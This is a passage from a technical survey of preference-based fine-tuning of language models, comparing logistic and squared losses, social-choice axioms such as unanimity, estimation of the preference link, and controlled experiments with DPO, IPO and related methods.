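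*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) applies this to a common way of building preference data, in which a model writes N answers, a judge picks the best, and the dataset pairs it with another answer. If the rejected answer is an independent draw from the same model, and no single answer is very likely, the logistic loss learns a score of (N − 1) log Q plus a constant, where Q is the share of the model's answers that the judge ranks lower. These scores order the answers correctly for every N, but the gaps between them are proportional to N − 1. An answer at the 90th percentile leads the median answer by 0.59 when N is 2 and by 4.1 when N is 8, although the judge's opinion of both is unchanged. In practice, the rejected answer usually comes from the same batch of N. The better answer then wins every time the pair appears, so if scores are unbounded,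 the gap grows without limit, as it does for unanimous pairs. For bounded scores, the paper proves that the result approaches that of the independent version as N grows.

Collapsing several judgements of each pair into a majority label changes the voting rule again. The dataset then records only that short beats medium, short beats long and medium beats long. All three labels fit one order, so the logistic loss puts short first and keeps widening the gaps between the scores. Halpern and colleagues equate this with another voting method, the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by how many head-to-head majorities they win. They note that many prominent systems prepare their labels this way.

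### How a loss can overrule a unanimous preference

When each answer's score can be set freely and all pairs are equally common, the logistic loss at least gives A a higher score than B if every annotator has a consistent ranking that places A above B. In that case A does at least as well as B against every other answer and also beats B, so it has a higher average win rate and therefore a higher score. A real reward model cannot set its scores freely, because it computes them from features of the text and adjusting one score moves others.

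*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest such model. Each answer has a fixed list of features, and its score is a weighted sum of them. This resembles a reward model in which training adjusts only the last layer. Each annotator also ranks answers by a weighted sum of the features, so the model could fit any one annotator perfectly. The paper proves that for every loss in a broad class, there are answers and annotators for which the fitted scores reverse a unanimous preference. In the notation used here, the class contains every convex loss that somewhere falls below its value at zero and either never rises as the gap grows or is strictly convex. It includes the logistic, hinge, exponential and squared losses.

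The construction starts with three answers that have two features each: a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Two annotators weight the features by (1, 1), so they rank the answers a, b, c. A third uses the weights (−1, 0) and ranks them in reverse, so every pair splits two to one. The best scores under the logistic loss are evenly spaced at 0.94, 0.47 and 0, and the weights (0.47, 0) produce them exactly. The fitted model gives the first feature a smaller positive weight than the majority does and gives the second no weight, because the first feature alone is enough to fit the averaged judgements of these three answers.

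We next add a near-copy of each answer. All three copies, a′, b′ and c′, have slightly less of the first feature, and c′ also has slightly more of the second. The two majority annotators prefer c′ to c because the gain in the second feature outweighs the drop in the first. The third annotator prefers c′ because it has less of the first feature, which that annotator dislikes. With shifts of 0.01 and 0.02, the logistic loss has its minimum near the weights (0.457, 0.023).

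| Answer | Features | Two annotators' score | Third annotator's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.936 |
| a′ | (1.99, 1) | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.931 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.479 |
| b′ | (0.99, 1) | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.475 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

All three annotators prefer c′ to c, and the fitted model prefers c. The unanimous pair does pull the weights towards the right order, but its two answers are so similar that the pull is weak, and twelve other comparisons between dissimilar answers outweigh it. (Ge and colleagues shift c′ up by less than they shift it left, and annotators with weights of (1, 1) would then not prefer it. Giving those annotators a larger weight on the second feature repairs the slip, and the theorem stands.)

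The example also breaks the rule that a model should reproduce the majority ranking when it can. The two annotators who agree form a majority on every pair, so the majority ranking is theirs, and the model could have reproduced it. Ge and colleagues show that training on majority labels fixes this for any loss that never increases with the gap and is lower at some gap than at zero. But they also prove that no rule for choosing feature weights can guarantee unanimity if it uses only the majority's choice on each pair, so training on majority labels can't guarantee it either.

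Non-convex losses can violate unanimity too. Ge and colleagues show this for a loss that counts 1 for each judgement the model gets wrong and 0 otherwise, which the theorem does not cover. They also give a method that satisfies both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top, considering only rankings that respect every unanimous preference. For each place, it chooses the answer with the most majority wins among those the features allow there. The method solves many small linear programs instead of running gradient descent on a loss. It produces only a ranking, so it does not determine the spacing between scores that later optimisation needs.

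The theorem proves that such reversals exist but does not show how common they are. The reversal in the table above is a difference of 0.004 between two almost identical answers, which would rarely matter by itself. It would matter more if a model applied the same bad weights to answers that differ more. For example, an answer at (−1, 2) would also score below c under the fitted weights, although all three annotators would clearly prefer it.

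### Restoring unanimity through the data

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, ask whether ordinary training can avoid the problem. They treat written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the annotators, so unanimity is more likely than it is among many people. Violating unanimity then means scoring an answer above one that is both more helpful and less harmful.

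More flexible models can still reverse a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, within suitable limits on the networks' weights. Their proofs use examples with more answers as the model gets more flexible. For polynomials of degree d, the example has d(d + 1) + 2 answers, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A large enough model could therefore handle any one of these examples, but for each model size there is an example on which it fails. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

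Changing the comparisons works, at least for weighted sums of features. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the fitted weights respect every unanimous preference, including those between answers the dataset never compared, if the vectors of feature differences between compared answers all have the same length and cover all directions equally. The loss must be convex, smooth and bounded below, must never rise with the gap, and must have a non-zero slope at zero. At least two annotators must also differ in direction. The logistic and exponential losses qualify, but the squared loss in IPO does not, because it rises once the gap exceeds its target.

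The proof is geometric. With uniform data, each annotator's loss depends only on the length of the fitted weight vector and its angle to that annotator's weights. If the fitted weights went against a direction that every annotator likes, turning them towards that direction without changing their length would reduce their angle to every annotator's weights. Every annotator's loss would then fall, so the original weights could not have been the minimum.

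Both conditions on the data have drawbacks. Without equal lengths, the logistic loss can violate unanimity even when directions are uniform. Dividing each feature difference by its length makes the lengths equal, but the loss then depends on the score gap per unit of distance between the answers instead of the score gap itself, which is a different assumption about how people choose. Covering all directions may require reweighting the data or collecting more, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons that would take. Language models represent text with thousands of features, so the number could be large.

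The majority condition still fails under uniform data for strictly convex losses. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. With two groups, the condition would force the model to adopt the first group's weights entirely if that group's share is 51%, and the second group's entirely if the first's share is 49%, even though a compromise might be better.

### What no loss shape can recover

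A win rate does not measure how much each person cares. Suppose 60% of annotators value the short summary above the medium one by 2, the other 40% value the medium one above the short one by 5, and all choose according to the logistic link. Short wins 53% of the time, although medium's average value is 0.8 higher. Short would also win 53% of the time in a population where everyone valued it above medium by 0.12. Both populations generate the same data, so no loss or method of estimating the link from those choices can distinguish them.

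Halpern and colleagues explain that this ambiguity arises for every link except a straight line. If each annotator followed the straight-line link, with no value gap outside its range of −1 to 1, the overall win rate would be one half plus half the average gap. The squared loss would then recover the differences in average value, however much annotators disagreed. But this depends on how people actually choose, so using the squared loss on people who choose by the logistic link does not recover the lost information.

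Gölz and colleagues measure how much value alignment methods can lose in the worst case. They scale each person's values to lie between 0 and 1 and model choices with a logistic link applied to k times the value gap, so a larger k makes people more likely to choose the answer they value more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. For large k, if each person contributes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about k/2. Reinforcement learning on a Bradley-Terry reward and DPO both have a distortion of at least about k, even with no penalty for leaving the reference model. With a limit on the distance from the reference, their distortion can grow exponentially in k. If the two answers in a pair are also sampled in a correlated way, k no longer bounds the distortion. These are worst cases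 over all possible populations, so they do not predict how much value a method loses on a typical one.

Nash learning from human feedback attains the k/2 bound. Instead of scoring answers, it looks for a model whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against any rival model's. With a limited set of answers and no reference model, this gives what voting theory calls a maximal lottery, which can handle cycles that single scores cannot. If three equal groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Each answer's average win rate is one half, so the logistic and squared losses give all three equal scores and predict an even split on every pair. The maximal lottery picks each answer a third of the time. In the example with three summaries, however, it always picks the short one, because a majority prefers it to each of the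 others. It therefore replaces the Borda compromise with majority rule, which the 40% who rank the short summary last may not consider an improvement.

Collecting a second comparison from each annotator can supply some of the missing information. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person can identify the mix of preferences in the population, under mild conditions on the answers and a model in which values are weighted sums of features. This requires the dataset to record which judgements came from the same annotator.

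## Estimating the link instead of assuming it

If raters share one scale of value but their errors are not logistic, the logistic loss fits the wrong win rates only because its link F has the wrong shape. Training can avoid this by keeping one score per answer and estimating F from the same comparisons. The probability that a rater picks the first answer is F(ρ), where ρ is the gap in log-ratios and F can be any increasing function. Statisticians call such a model semiparametric because the scores depend on parameters, here the language model's weights, while the link has no set formula.

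### What the comparisons determine

However much data there is, it can at best determine the scores up to a shift and a scale. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the gaps between scores. Doubling every score doubles the gaps, but stretching the link by the same factor keeps the probabilities the same.

With few answers, the same majorities can fit sets of scores that differ by more than a shift or change of scale. Suppose three answers have scores of 0, 1 and 3 and raters follow the logistic link, so the gaps of 1, 2 and 3 produce majorities of 73%, 88% and 95%. Scores of 0, 1 and 2.5 fit equally well with a different link that gives 73% at a gap of 1, 88% at 1.5 and 95% at 2.5. Adding a fourth answer with a score of 2 under the logistic link rules out this alternative. Each answer is then preferred to the next one down by 73% of raters, and under a strictly increasing link equal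 majorities mean equal gaps, so the four scores must be evenly spaced. As more answers fill in the range, the requirement that gaps add up rules out every alternative set of scores except those that differ by a shift or change of scale.

Many preference datasets contain only one pair per prompt, so there are no score gaps to add up. If the model could set each gap separately, any increasing transformation of the gaps would fit the data equally well once the link was changed to match. Identifying the link then depends on the model computing scores from text, so that it cannot stretch the large gaps without disturbing the small ones. Formally, no two models in the class being trained can have gaps that are functions of each other, unless one set of gaps is a multiple of the other. This condition is hard to check for large language models.

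The missing scale matters under the usual objective, where β is a fixed weight on the KL divergence, because doubling the rewards doubles every shift in log-ratio. It doesn't matter if the designer instead limits the average divergence from the reference. The optimal model is still P_ref exp(r/β)/Z, but β is now set so that the divergence equals the limit. Doubling the rewards therefore doubles β and leaves the model unchanged. The ratio between the reward gaps on two prompts still matters, because the limit applies to the average over prompts.

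This adjustment can come after training. Given a trained model P, the family

P_ref^(1 − 1/β) × P^(1/β), rescaled to sum to one,

contains a version at each distance from the reference, and a search over β finds the one that meets the limit. For a language model, the practical approximation mixes the two models' next-token scores (logits) in the same proportions at every step. It works well if the trained model has stayed close to the reference.

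### Three ways to train without a known link

The most direct method fits the link and the model together. It sorts the comparisons by their gap under the current model and finds the increasing curve that makes the recorded choices most probable. An old algorithm called pool-adjacent-violators finds this curve exactly. If four groups of comparisons, in order of gap, have win rates of 60%, 50%, 80% and 90%, the first two are in the wrong order, so the algorithm merges them at 55% (for groups of equal size) and leaves the others unchanged. Training then holds the curve fixed, makes some gradient updates to the model, and refits the curve. This is difficult because the fitted curve is a staircase. Each step is flat, so the gradient there gives no direction, and small changes in the model can reorder the comparisons and move the steps. No theoretical result yet shows how fast this method's error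 falls with more data.

A second method replaces the staircase with a smooth regression. It estimates the link at a gap u as the average win rate of comparisons with gaps near u, giving the nearest ones the most weight. The estimate for each comparison leaves out that comparison's own label, which would otherwise help predict itself. The model then trains on the negative logarithm of the estimated probabilities, as in DPO but with the estimated curve in place of the logistic one. The curve need not slope upwards, so a model with every gap reversed would fit just as well. A final check of whether gaps and labels are positively correlated determines the sign. The method's main advantage is that errors in the estimated link affect the trained model roughly in proportion to their square, so a moderately good estimate is enough.

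The third method needs no link at all. It takes two comparisons at a time and uses the fact that, under any increasing link, a comparison that the first answer won should tend to have a larger gap than one that the first answer lost. Write ρ₁ and ρ₂ for the gaps in two records, each with the winner first. Turning the second record round makes its gap −ρ₂, so the model orders the two correctly if ρ₁ > −ρ₂, or ρ₁ + ρ₂ > 0. The best model orders as many such combinations as possible. Counting them gives a step function that gradient descent cannot use, so the practical version replaces the count with

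log(1 + exp(−(ρ₁ + ρ₂)))

averaged over all combinations in a batch.

This replacement brings the logistic assumption back. Suppose a share p of raters prefer A in a single pair of answers, and z is A's lead. Two random records both favour A with probability p², which gives a sum of 2z, and both favour B with probability (1 − p)², which gives −2z. If they disagree, the sum is zero. The average loss is lowest when exp(2z) = p²/(1 − p)², so z is the log-odds, exactly as in DPO. The same calculation works for two different pairs of answers. If the model can fit every gap, the practical version has the same target as DPO. It can improve on DPO only when the model cannot fit every gap or when data are limited.

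Avoiding the link may also require more data. For one rich class of models, halving the proven error bound takes 16 times as much data for the second method and about 4,000 times as much for the ranking method (with the exact count). These bounds are upper limits, so the practical difference may be much smaller.

### What a wrong logistic link cost

A fair test needs known rewards, so that only the link varies. One simulation has ten possible answers per prompt, a small neural network as the model, and 1,000 comparisons per run, with 1,000 runs. The simulated raters follow

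F(u) = ½ σ(4(u − s)) + ½ σ(4(u + s))

where σ is the logistic curve and u the reward gap. At s = 0 this is an ordinary logistic link. One can read larger values of s as position bias: half the raters favour whichever answer comes first by s, and the other half favour the second by the same amount. At s = 1.5, the largest value in the simulation, a reward gap of 1 produces a 56% majority and a gap of 2 produces 94%. In log-odds these are 0.24 and 2.76, so the logistic loss would treat the second gap as more than eleven times the first.

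All the methods did well at s = 0. With the distance from the reference held fixed, DPO's average reward fell as s grew. The ranking method held up somewhat better at small s but then fell too, as expected from its logistic replacement. The joint fit's reward was nearly constant but lower, probably because of its rough loss surface. It dropped a little at large s, where the link is almost flat around zero and each choice between similar answers carries little information. The regression method earned the highest reward at every s.

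The corresponding experiment with a language model gave less clear results. It used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts, each with two answers from the reference model. A separate reward model scored the answers, and simulated raters chose between them according to those scores. The first two methods appeared noisier and possibly unstable, and the ranking method offered the best balance of simplicity and robustness.

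The experiment is a better test of whether these methods can train a language model at all than of how much harm a badly wrong link does. Each run had only 100 batches of four comparisons, so the regression method had at most 400 labels for estimating its curve, at gaps computed by earlier versions of the model. The evaluation covered only 64 prompts. The link was also milder, because it left out the factor of 4 inside σ. At s = 1.5, for reward gaps up to twice their standard deviation, it stays within about one percentage point of a logistic curve with all gaps shrunk by a third. Shrinking the gaps makes no difference once the distance from the reference is fixed, so DPO's assumption was nearly right at shifts of that size.

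### Fitting the link to sports results

Comparisons between players or teams are a simpler setting, since each competitor has one score and plays repeatedly. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, starts from the ordinary logistic model and alternates between fitting the scores with the link held fixed and fitting an increasing link to the score differences. The link is fitted by pool-adjacent-violators, with straight lines joining the fitted points. Neither step can increase the error on the training data. But once the logistic link is replaced, fitting the scores is no longer a convex problem, so the procedure may stop at a local minimum. Too many rounds also overfit, so Yamasaki chose the number of rounds by cross-validation. In most of the simulations, the best version replaced the link once and never refitted the scores.

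The table gives the average squared error in predicted win rates for pairs left out of training, first for the logistic model and then for the fitted link. Each figure is an average over 1,000 random splits.

| Share of pairs used for training | 10% | 30% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, Premier League 2024/25 | 0.219 → 0.213 | 0.134 → 0.131 | 0.093 → 0.094 | 0.088 → 0.089 |
| Baseball, MLB 2025 | 0.141 → 0.136 | 0.077 → 0.077 | 0.065 → 0.066 | 0.064 → 0.064 |
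| Tennis, ATP 2025 | 0.427 → 0.414 | 0.402 → 0.340 | 0.267 → 0.263 | 0.254 → 0.253 |

In football and baseball, the fitted link clearly helped only when data were very scarce, and one would not expect to learn the shape of a curve from so little data. Yamasaki found the same gain in simulations where the logistic link was correct, and attributes it to the logistic model overfitting. When most of the pairs were available, the logistic link predicted slightly better.

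In tennis, which looks like the stronger case, the fitted link probably helped by making overconfident predictions less extreme, and a penalty on large scores might have done the same. Only 2,522 of about 104,000 possible pairs of players met during the season, most of them once. Both models did worse at every split than predicting 50% for every match, which gives a squared error of at most 0.25. Yamasaki suggests that the gains may come from correcting the link, but notes that this is difficult to verify.

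The evidence that fitting the link makes a real correction comes from simulations with a heavy-tailed Cauchy link, where upsets remain fairly common even at large gaps. The fitted link also improved predictions in these simulations when data were plentiful. The gain disappeared when the true link was logistic.

Rankings improved in most cases, but this isn't strong evidence about the link either. With 25 players, 25 matches per pair and 90% of pairs in training, the rank correlation with held-out results rose from 0.783 to 0.796 under the Cauchy link and from 0.803 to 0.815 under the logistic link. Yamasaki attributes such gains to ties. A fitted link can be flat around zero, and the model then leaves closely matched players tied.

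The fitted link can also give a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and the logarithmic loss is then infinite if the predicted loser wins even once. Yamasaki therefore used squared error, and considers the model unsuitable for predicting probabilities under the logarithmic loss. The language-model experiment avoided the problem by keeping estimated probabilities away from 0 and 1 and mixing in a logistic curve with 5% weight.

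### One link for every prompt and rater

Even a flexible link is a single function applied to every prompt. Suppose raters check answers to a mathematics question carefully but skim answers to an essay question, so that their errors are twice as large on the essays. With logistic errors, a value gap of 1 gives a 73% majority on the mathematics question and a 62% majority on the essay question. A method that uses one link for both will underestimate the value gap between the essays, and the trained model will then change less on essay prompts than it should.

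Allowing the noise to vary freely from pair to pair removes this error but loses much of the information. If we assume only that the better answer wins more than half the time, we can learn from the comparisons which answer is better but, except in very simple models, not by how much. When the policy can move only a limited distance from the reference, the best way to move depends on the size of those differences.

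Estimating the link also doesn't help when groups disagree, as with those that ranked the short, medium and long summaries differently. Their combined majorities violate strong stochastic transitivity, which every increasing link imposes.

### Leaving out the link altogether

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, rank whole language models on a leaderboard without assuming that win rates come from scores. A flexible classifier first estimates, for each prompt, the probability that one model's answer beats another's. A formula chosen in advance then turns these probabilities into scores. The formula can give each model its average win rate, or it can find the scores whose differences best fit the log-odds by least squares.

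The second formula gives the Bradley-Terry scores when that model is true and is still meaningful when it is false. When it covers every pair of models, each model's score is its average log-odds of winning against all the models, with the comparison to itself counted as zero. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 75%, the scores are 0.73, 0 and −0.73. Minimising the logistic loss on the same win rates gives 0.76, 0 and −0.76, so the two methods differ slightly when no Bradley-Terry model fits. The formula uses log-odds to define the score, without assuming anything about how people choose. Other definitions are possible, and someone has to pick one. On 32,980 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from pairs of models, the log-odds scores departed further from the published ranking than average win rates did. That ranking is not a ground truth, so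 the difference does not show which definition is better.

Errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the scores. Frauen and colleagues correct for these errors using the difference between recorded and predicted choices, with more weight on pairs that are rare in the data. In simulations with 1,000 prompts, the correction reduced the error in the log-odds scores from 0.62 to 0.25. Intervals meant to contain the true scores 95% of the time did so in 90% of runs with the correction, compared with 9% without it.

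They also tested how the Bradley-Terry assumption affects accuracy. An estimator that relied on it was the most accurate when simulated choices followed the model exactly, but the estimator without it did better when choices departed from the model. Assuming a correct link therefore improves estimates from limited data, which is a reason to keep the logistic curve if it is roughly right.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related safeguard in training. With enough data, its method approaches the correct result if either the preference model or the reference policy (the distribution the answers come from) is correct. This is useful when the designer generated the answers with a known model, but less so for a public dataset with answers from many sources.

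The nonparametric approach suits leaderboards because they compare the same few models many times. Even there, Frauen and colleagues warn that the estimates become unstable when some pairs of models are very rarely compared, and that the correction fails if the reasons a comparison is missing are related to its outcome. In preference training, an individual answer may appear only once, so a model has to estimate each pair's win rate almost entirely by generalising from other texts.

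## Controlled comparisons in fine-tuning language models

In theory, the logistic and squared losses should differ on unanimous pairs, in long training runs, and whenever both use the same β. Researchers test whether these differences affect the finished model by training copies of one model on the same comparisons and changing only the loss. Two teams at Google did this with the Reddit summaries and seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

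### One task, two results

In 2024, Tang and colleagues compared six losses on the DPO score: logistic, squared, hinge, exponential, truncated squared and Savage. They first trained an 11-billion-parameter model to predict which of two summaries people prefer. They used this model both to relabel the whole dataset and to judge the results, so its predictions were the ground truth by definition. They then trained much smaller T5 models (an older Google family) for 20,000 steps with each loss, using β values that spanned at least 0.01 to 100. Every 2,000 steps, they measured how often the judge rated the trained model's summaries above those of a strong, fixed baseline.

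All six losses gave nearly the same curve of win rate against KL divergence from the starting model. Win rate rose and later fell as the model moved away from its starting point, and the peaks were about equally high and came at about the same KL divergence. The exponential loss did slightly better, but Tang and colleagues doubt that the difference is statistically significant. The losses differed in their best β, which was about 1 for the squared and truncated squared losses and about 10 for most of the others. These values are rough, and elsewhere in the paper the best β for the logistic loss is nearer 1.

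The tenfold difference in the best β is larger than the losses' curvature at zero predicts. Based on curvature, the best β for the logistic loss should be only twice that for the squared loss, and the best β for the exponential loss should match that for the squared loss. But the exponential loss performed best at the same β as the logistic loss. The losses' behavior at large gaps, where the squared losses stop widening the gap or start to narrow it, seems to have mattered more.

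In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels and used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model, to compare 2,000 summaries with those of the starting model. Every loss now did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and their best results were again similar. In head-to-head comparisons at β = 0.1, the losses mostly performed about equally well. Changing the labels and the judge moved the best β about as much as changing the loss had.

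In an experiment published in 2025, Agarwal and colleagues trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on the human labels. They tested only the logistic and squared losses, with β at 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the summaries with those of the starting model. Summary quality improved at a similar rate under both losses at first. Under the logistic loss it peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while under the squared loss it held until training ended at 20,000 steps. This happened with and without a reference model in the score, though including one gave a small but consistent advantage under the squared loss.

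By the end of training, the average gap in log-ratios was about 73 under the logistic loss and about 5 under the squared loss. At β = 0.1, the value used for the logistic run, a gap of 46 already corresponds to a predicted probability of 99%, and a gap of 73 corresponds to 99.93%, far more agreement than one would expect on summaries of Reddit posts. The logistic model had evidently memorised individual labels. Both answers in a pair had also become much less likely under this model, and the rejected answer's probability fell faster than the preferred one's. The squared loss lowered both probabilities only slightly.

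### What the curvature theorem proves

Agarwal and colleagues explain the collapse with a theorem about the curvature of the loss. The theorem compares the trained model with a benchmark model that attains the loss's best gap on every pair. If training ends with an average loss within ε of the benchmark's, the theorem gives an upper bound on the KL divergence between the two models.

The proof begins with the gaps. If the average loss curves upwards around the benchmark at a rate of at least c, an excess loss of ε allows a mean squared error in the gaps of at most 2ε/c. That error concerns answers in the dataset. A coverage constant C limits how much larger it can be on the answers the benchmark model would write. Converting errors in log-probability into a KL divergence then gives a bound whose leading term, for small ε, is proportional to

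√(Cε/c)

The theorem assumes that log-probabilities and losses are bounded, and that the best gap for a pair depends only on the share of raters who prefer each answer. A single model in the class being trained must attain the best gap for every pair. The dataset must also cover the kind of answers the benchmark produces, or C could be enormous.

The squared loss has a curvature of 2 at every score gap. The curvature of the logistic loss is F(z)(1 − F(z)), which is 0.25 at zero and falls as the gap grows. At the end of training, Agarwal and colleagues measured a curvature of 2 for the squared loss and 0.0007 for the logistic loss. When a loss is that flat, a large error in the gap barely raises it, so we can infer little about the model from a low loss.

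The theorem measures the distance to each loss's own benchmark, and the two benchmarks differ, so it does not show that the squared loss leads to a better model. The squared loss's benchmark relies on the straight-line link, which Agarwal and colleagues concede is less realistic than Bradley-Terry. They also prove a version for models that attain the best gaps only approximately. In that version, the mismatch adds to ε, and more data does not remove it.

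The figure of 0.0007 also exaggerates how flat the logistic loss is. It measures the curvature at the gap the overtrained model had reached, whereas the theorem concerns the average loss over raters, including those who disagree. If 75% of raters prefer one answer, widening the score gap from its best value of 1.10 to 7.3 raises the average logistic loss from 0.56 to 1.83, because the loss on each dissenting judgement is now more than 7. That rise gives a c of about 0.066, a hundred times the reported value. The squared loss still has more curvature, but by a factor of 30 instead of 3,000. The logistic loss is nearly flat only when the training data contain no dissent, as in repeated training on one label per pair.

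### Why the two studies differ

| | Tang and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Range of β | 0.01 to 100 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Training steps | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 and 0.00003 | 0.0001 |
| Labels | 11-billion-parameter model, then human | human |
| Result reported | near-best saved models | whole training curve |

The range of β probably doesn't explain the difference between the two teams' results. Agarwal and colleagues searched from 0.1 to 1, and with human labels, which both teams used, Tang and colleagues found the best values in that same range. The logistic loss's optimum near β = 10 came from the relabelled data.

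The choice of β within that range matters more. The published curves compare the logistic loss at β = 0.1 with the squared loss at β = 0.5, which sets a target of 2 for the log-ratio gap. The matching β for the squared loss would have been 0.05, which sets a target of 20. Much of the difference between the final gaps of 73 and 5 therefore comes from regularising the squared-loss run about ten times as strongly as the logistic one. Agarwal and colleagues also tried the logistic loss at β = 1, which matches the squared loss at 0.5, but report that 0.1 gave the best results. If they judged by the peak, they may have passed over a setting that peaked lower but lasted longer.

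Both teams trained for the same number of steps, but Agarwal and colleagues used a learning rate three to ten times as high. The learning rate times the number of steps is a crude measure of how far training has gone. By that measure, the slower runs of Tang and colleagues went as far as Agarwal and colleagues had gone by about step 3,000, and the faster ones as far as about step 7,000. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the logistic loss peaked at step 2,000 and had collapsed by about step 5,000. The peak coincides with the end of the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises to its full value. It also comes close to the end of the first pass through the data, since 2,000 steps of 32 pairs make 64,000 comparisons. From then on, the model saw the same labels again at the highest learning rate.

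Tang and colleagues' choice of checkpoint hides such a collapse. They summarise each β by the 90th percentile over saved models, which is close to the second or third best, so a model that does well early and badly later can still score highly. Agarwal and colleagues show the whole run, which makes the collapse visible.

The results are therefore compatible. With a suitable β and a well-chosen stopping point, the losses reach similar quality, and the squared loss with a modest target degrades less when training goes on too long. This is an inference from two studies that differ in several ways. Running both losses at matched values of β under both learning rates would test it directly, but neither team did this. The size of the collapse is also somewhat uncertain, because the Gemini judge's instructions described a rater who prefers "very short" summaries. If the logistic loss made summaries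 longer, the judge would have penalised the extra length separately from any loss of quality.

The squared loss does not always prevent overtraining. In 2024, Shi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on UltraFeedback, with six settings each for DPO, IPO (the squared loss) and a hinge loss. After about 1,000 steps, roughly half a pass through the data, the runs with the largest likelihood gaps started to lose quality under both DPO and IPO. IPO's finite target gives little protection if β is so small that the target is far away. Quality was judged by a reward model, so the drop could partly reflect that model's biases.

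The hinge runs failed differently. Under DPO and IPO, quality often began to decline when the model started to concentrate its probability on fewer of the ten most likely next tokens. Under the hinge, the distribution over those ten kept flattening and their combined probability fell, so the model increasingly picked unlikely tokens. Shi and colleagues suggest that the hinge regularises differently. Their hinge loss also used average log-probabilities without a reference model and added a term to keep preferred answers likely, so the difference can't be attributed to the corner in the loss.

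### Giving every method its own β

The most thorough comparison since then is by Gorbatovski and colleagues. Its 2026 version covers eight methods and five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For every method, they ran the same supervised stage and then trained for one pass over the preference pairs. For most methods, they tried at least six values of β, each with three or four learning rates, and reported the best result.

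Their tests measure different things. For summarization, GPT-4o compared 500 summaries from a Llama model with reference summaries. For chat, the table below uses ArenaHard, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to difficult user requests with those of a fixed model. The mathematics score is the average percentage of correct final answers on six benchmarks and needs no judge.

| Method | Summaries, 3B | Chat, 8B | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 14B |
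|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 35.6 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO (logistic) | 91.2 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO (squared) | 91.4 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO, preference term only | 90.2 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 91.8 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 87.2 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

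DPO and IPO use the same score, so comparing them isolates the effect of the loss's shape. On the summaries, they differ by one win in 500. On chat, they differ by 0.1 points, and each score is uncertain by nearly 2. In mathematics, DPO leads by 0.2 and 0.5 points. The larger lead slightly exceeds the spread between random seeds, but the seeds seem to vary how the model samples its answers, and a second training run could differ by more. These tests would reveal a large difference between the losses but could easily miss one of one or two points.

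The best values of β that Gorbatovski and colleagues found agree quite well with the prediction that the squared loss needs half the β that DPO does. The next table compares them with the prediction, with their IPO values doubled to fit the convention used here.

| Task and model | Best β for DPO | Predicted β for IPO | Best β for IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama 3B | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
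| Chat, Llama 3B | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Chat, Llama 8B | 0.003 | 0.0015 | 0.002 |
| Chat, Mistral 7B | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.002 |
| Mathematics, Qwen 7B | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen 14B | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.01 |

The prediction is never wrong by more than a factor of 2.5, and neighbouring values in the search were up to a factor of 5 apart. DPO's best β varies between tasks by a factor of more than 30, so a comparison that fixes β for all methods can favour whichever loss suits that value. Gorbatovski and colleagues criticise a 2025 comparison by Saeidi and colleagues for this.

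Small values of β may also explain why the two losses performed so similarly on chat. With the 8-billion-parameter model, even a log-ratio gap of 73 would give a score gap of only 0.22 for DPO and 0.15 for IPO. At those gaps, the slope of the logistic loss is still 89% of its initial value, and the slope of the squared loss is 85%. Both loss curves were therefore almost straight over the range that training probably covered, so the choice of shape made little difference at the settings that tuning selected.

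One pass through UltraFeedback takes about 480 steps at their batch size, so these runs also can't show whether one loss holds up better than the other in longer training. The results apply to the usual practice of short training with a tuned β, and don't show what happens when β is poorly chosen or training is long.

The tuning was not entirely equal. For the 8-billion-parameter chat model, SimPO was tried at only one learning rate, while DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate tried and might have improved further at a higher one. Gorbatovski and colleagues also seem to have chosen settings using the same benchmarks they used for the final scores. This probably inflated the scores, especially for methods tried with more settings, because the best of many noisy results is usually too high.

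### Pairs, single answers and scores

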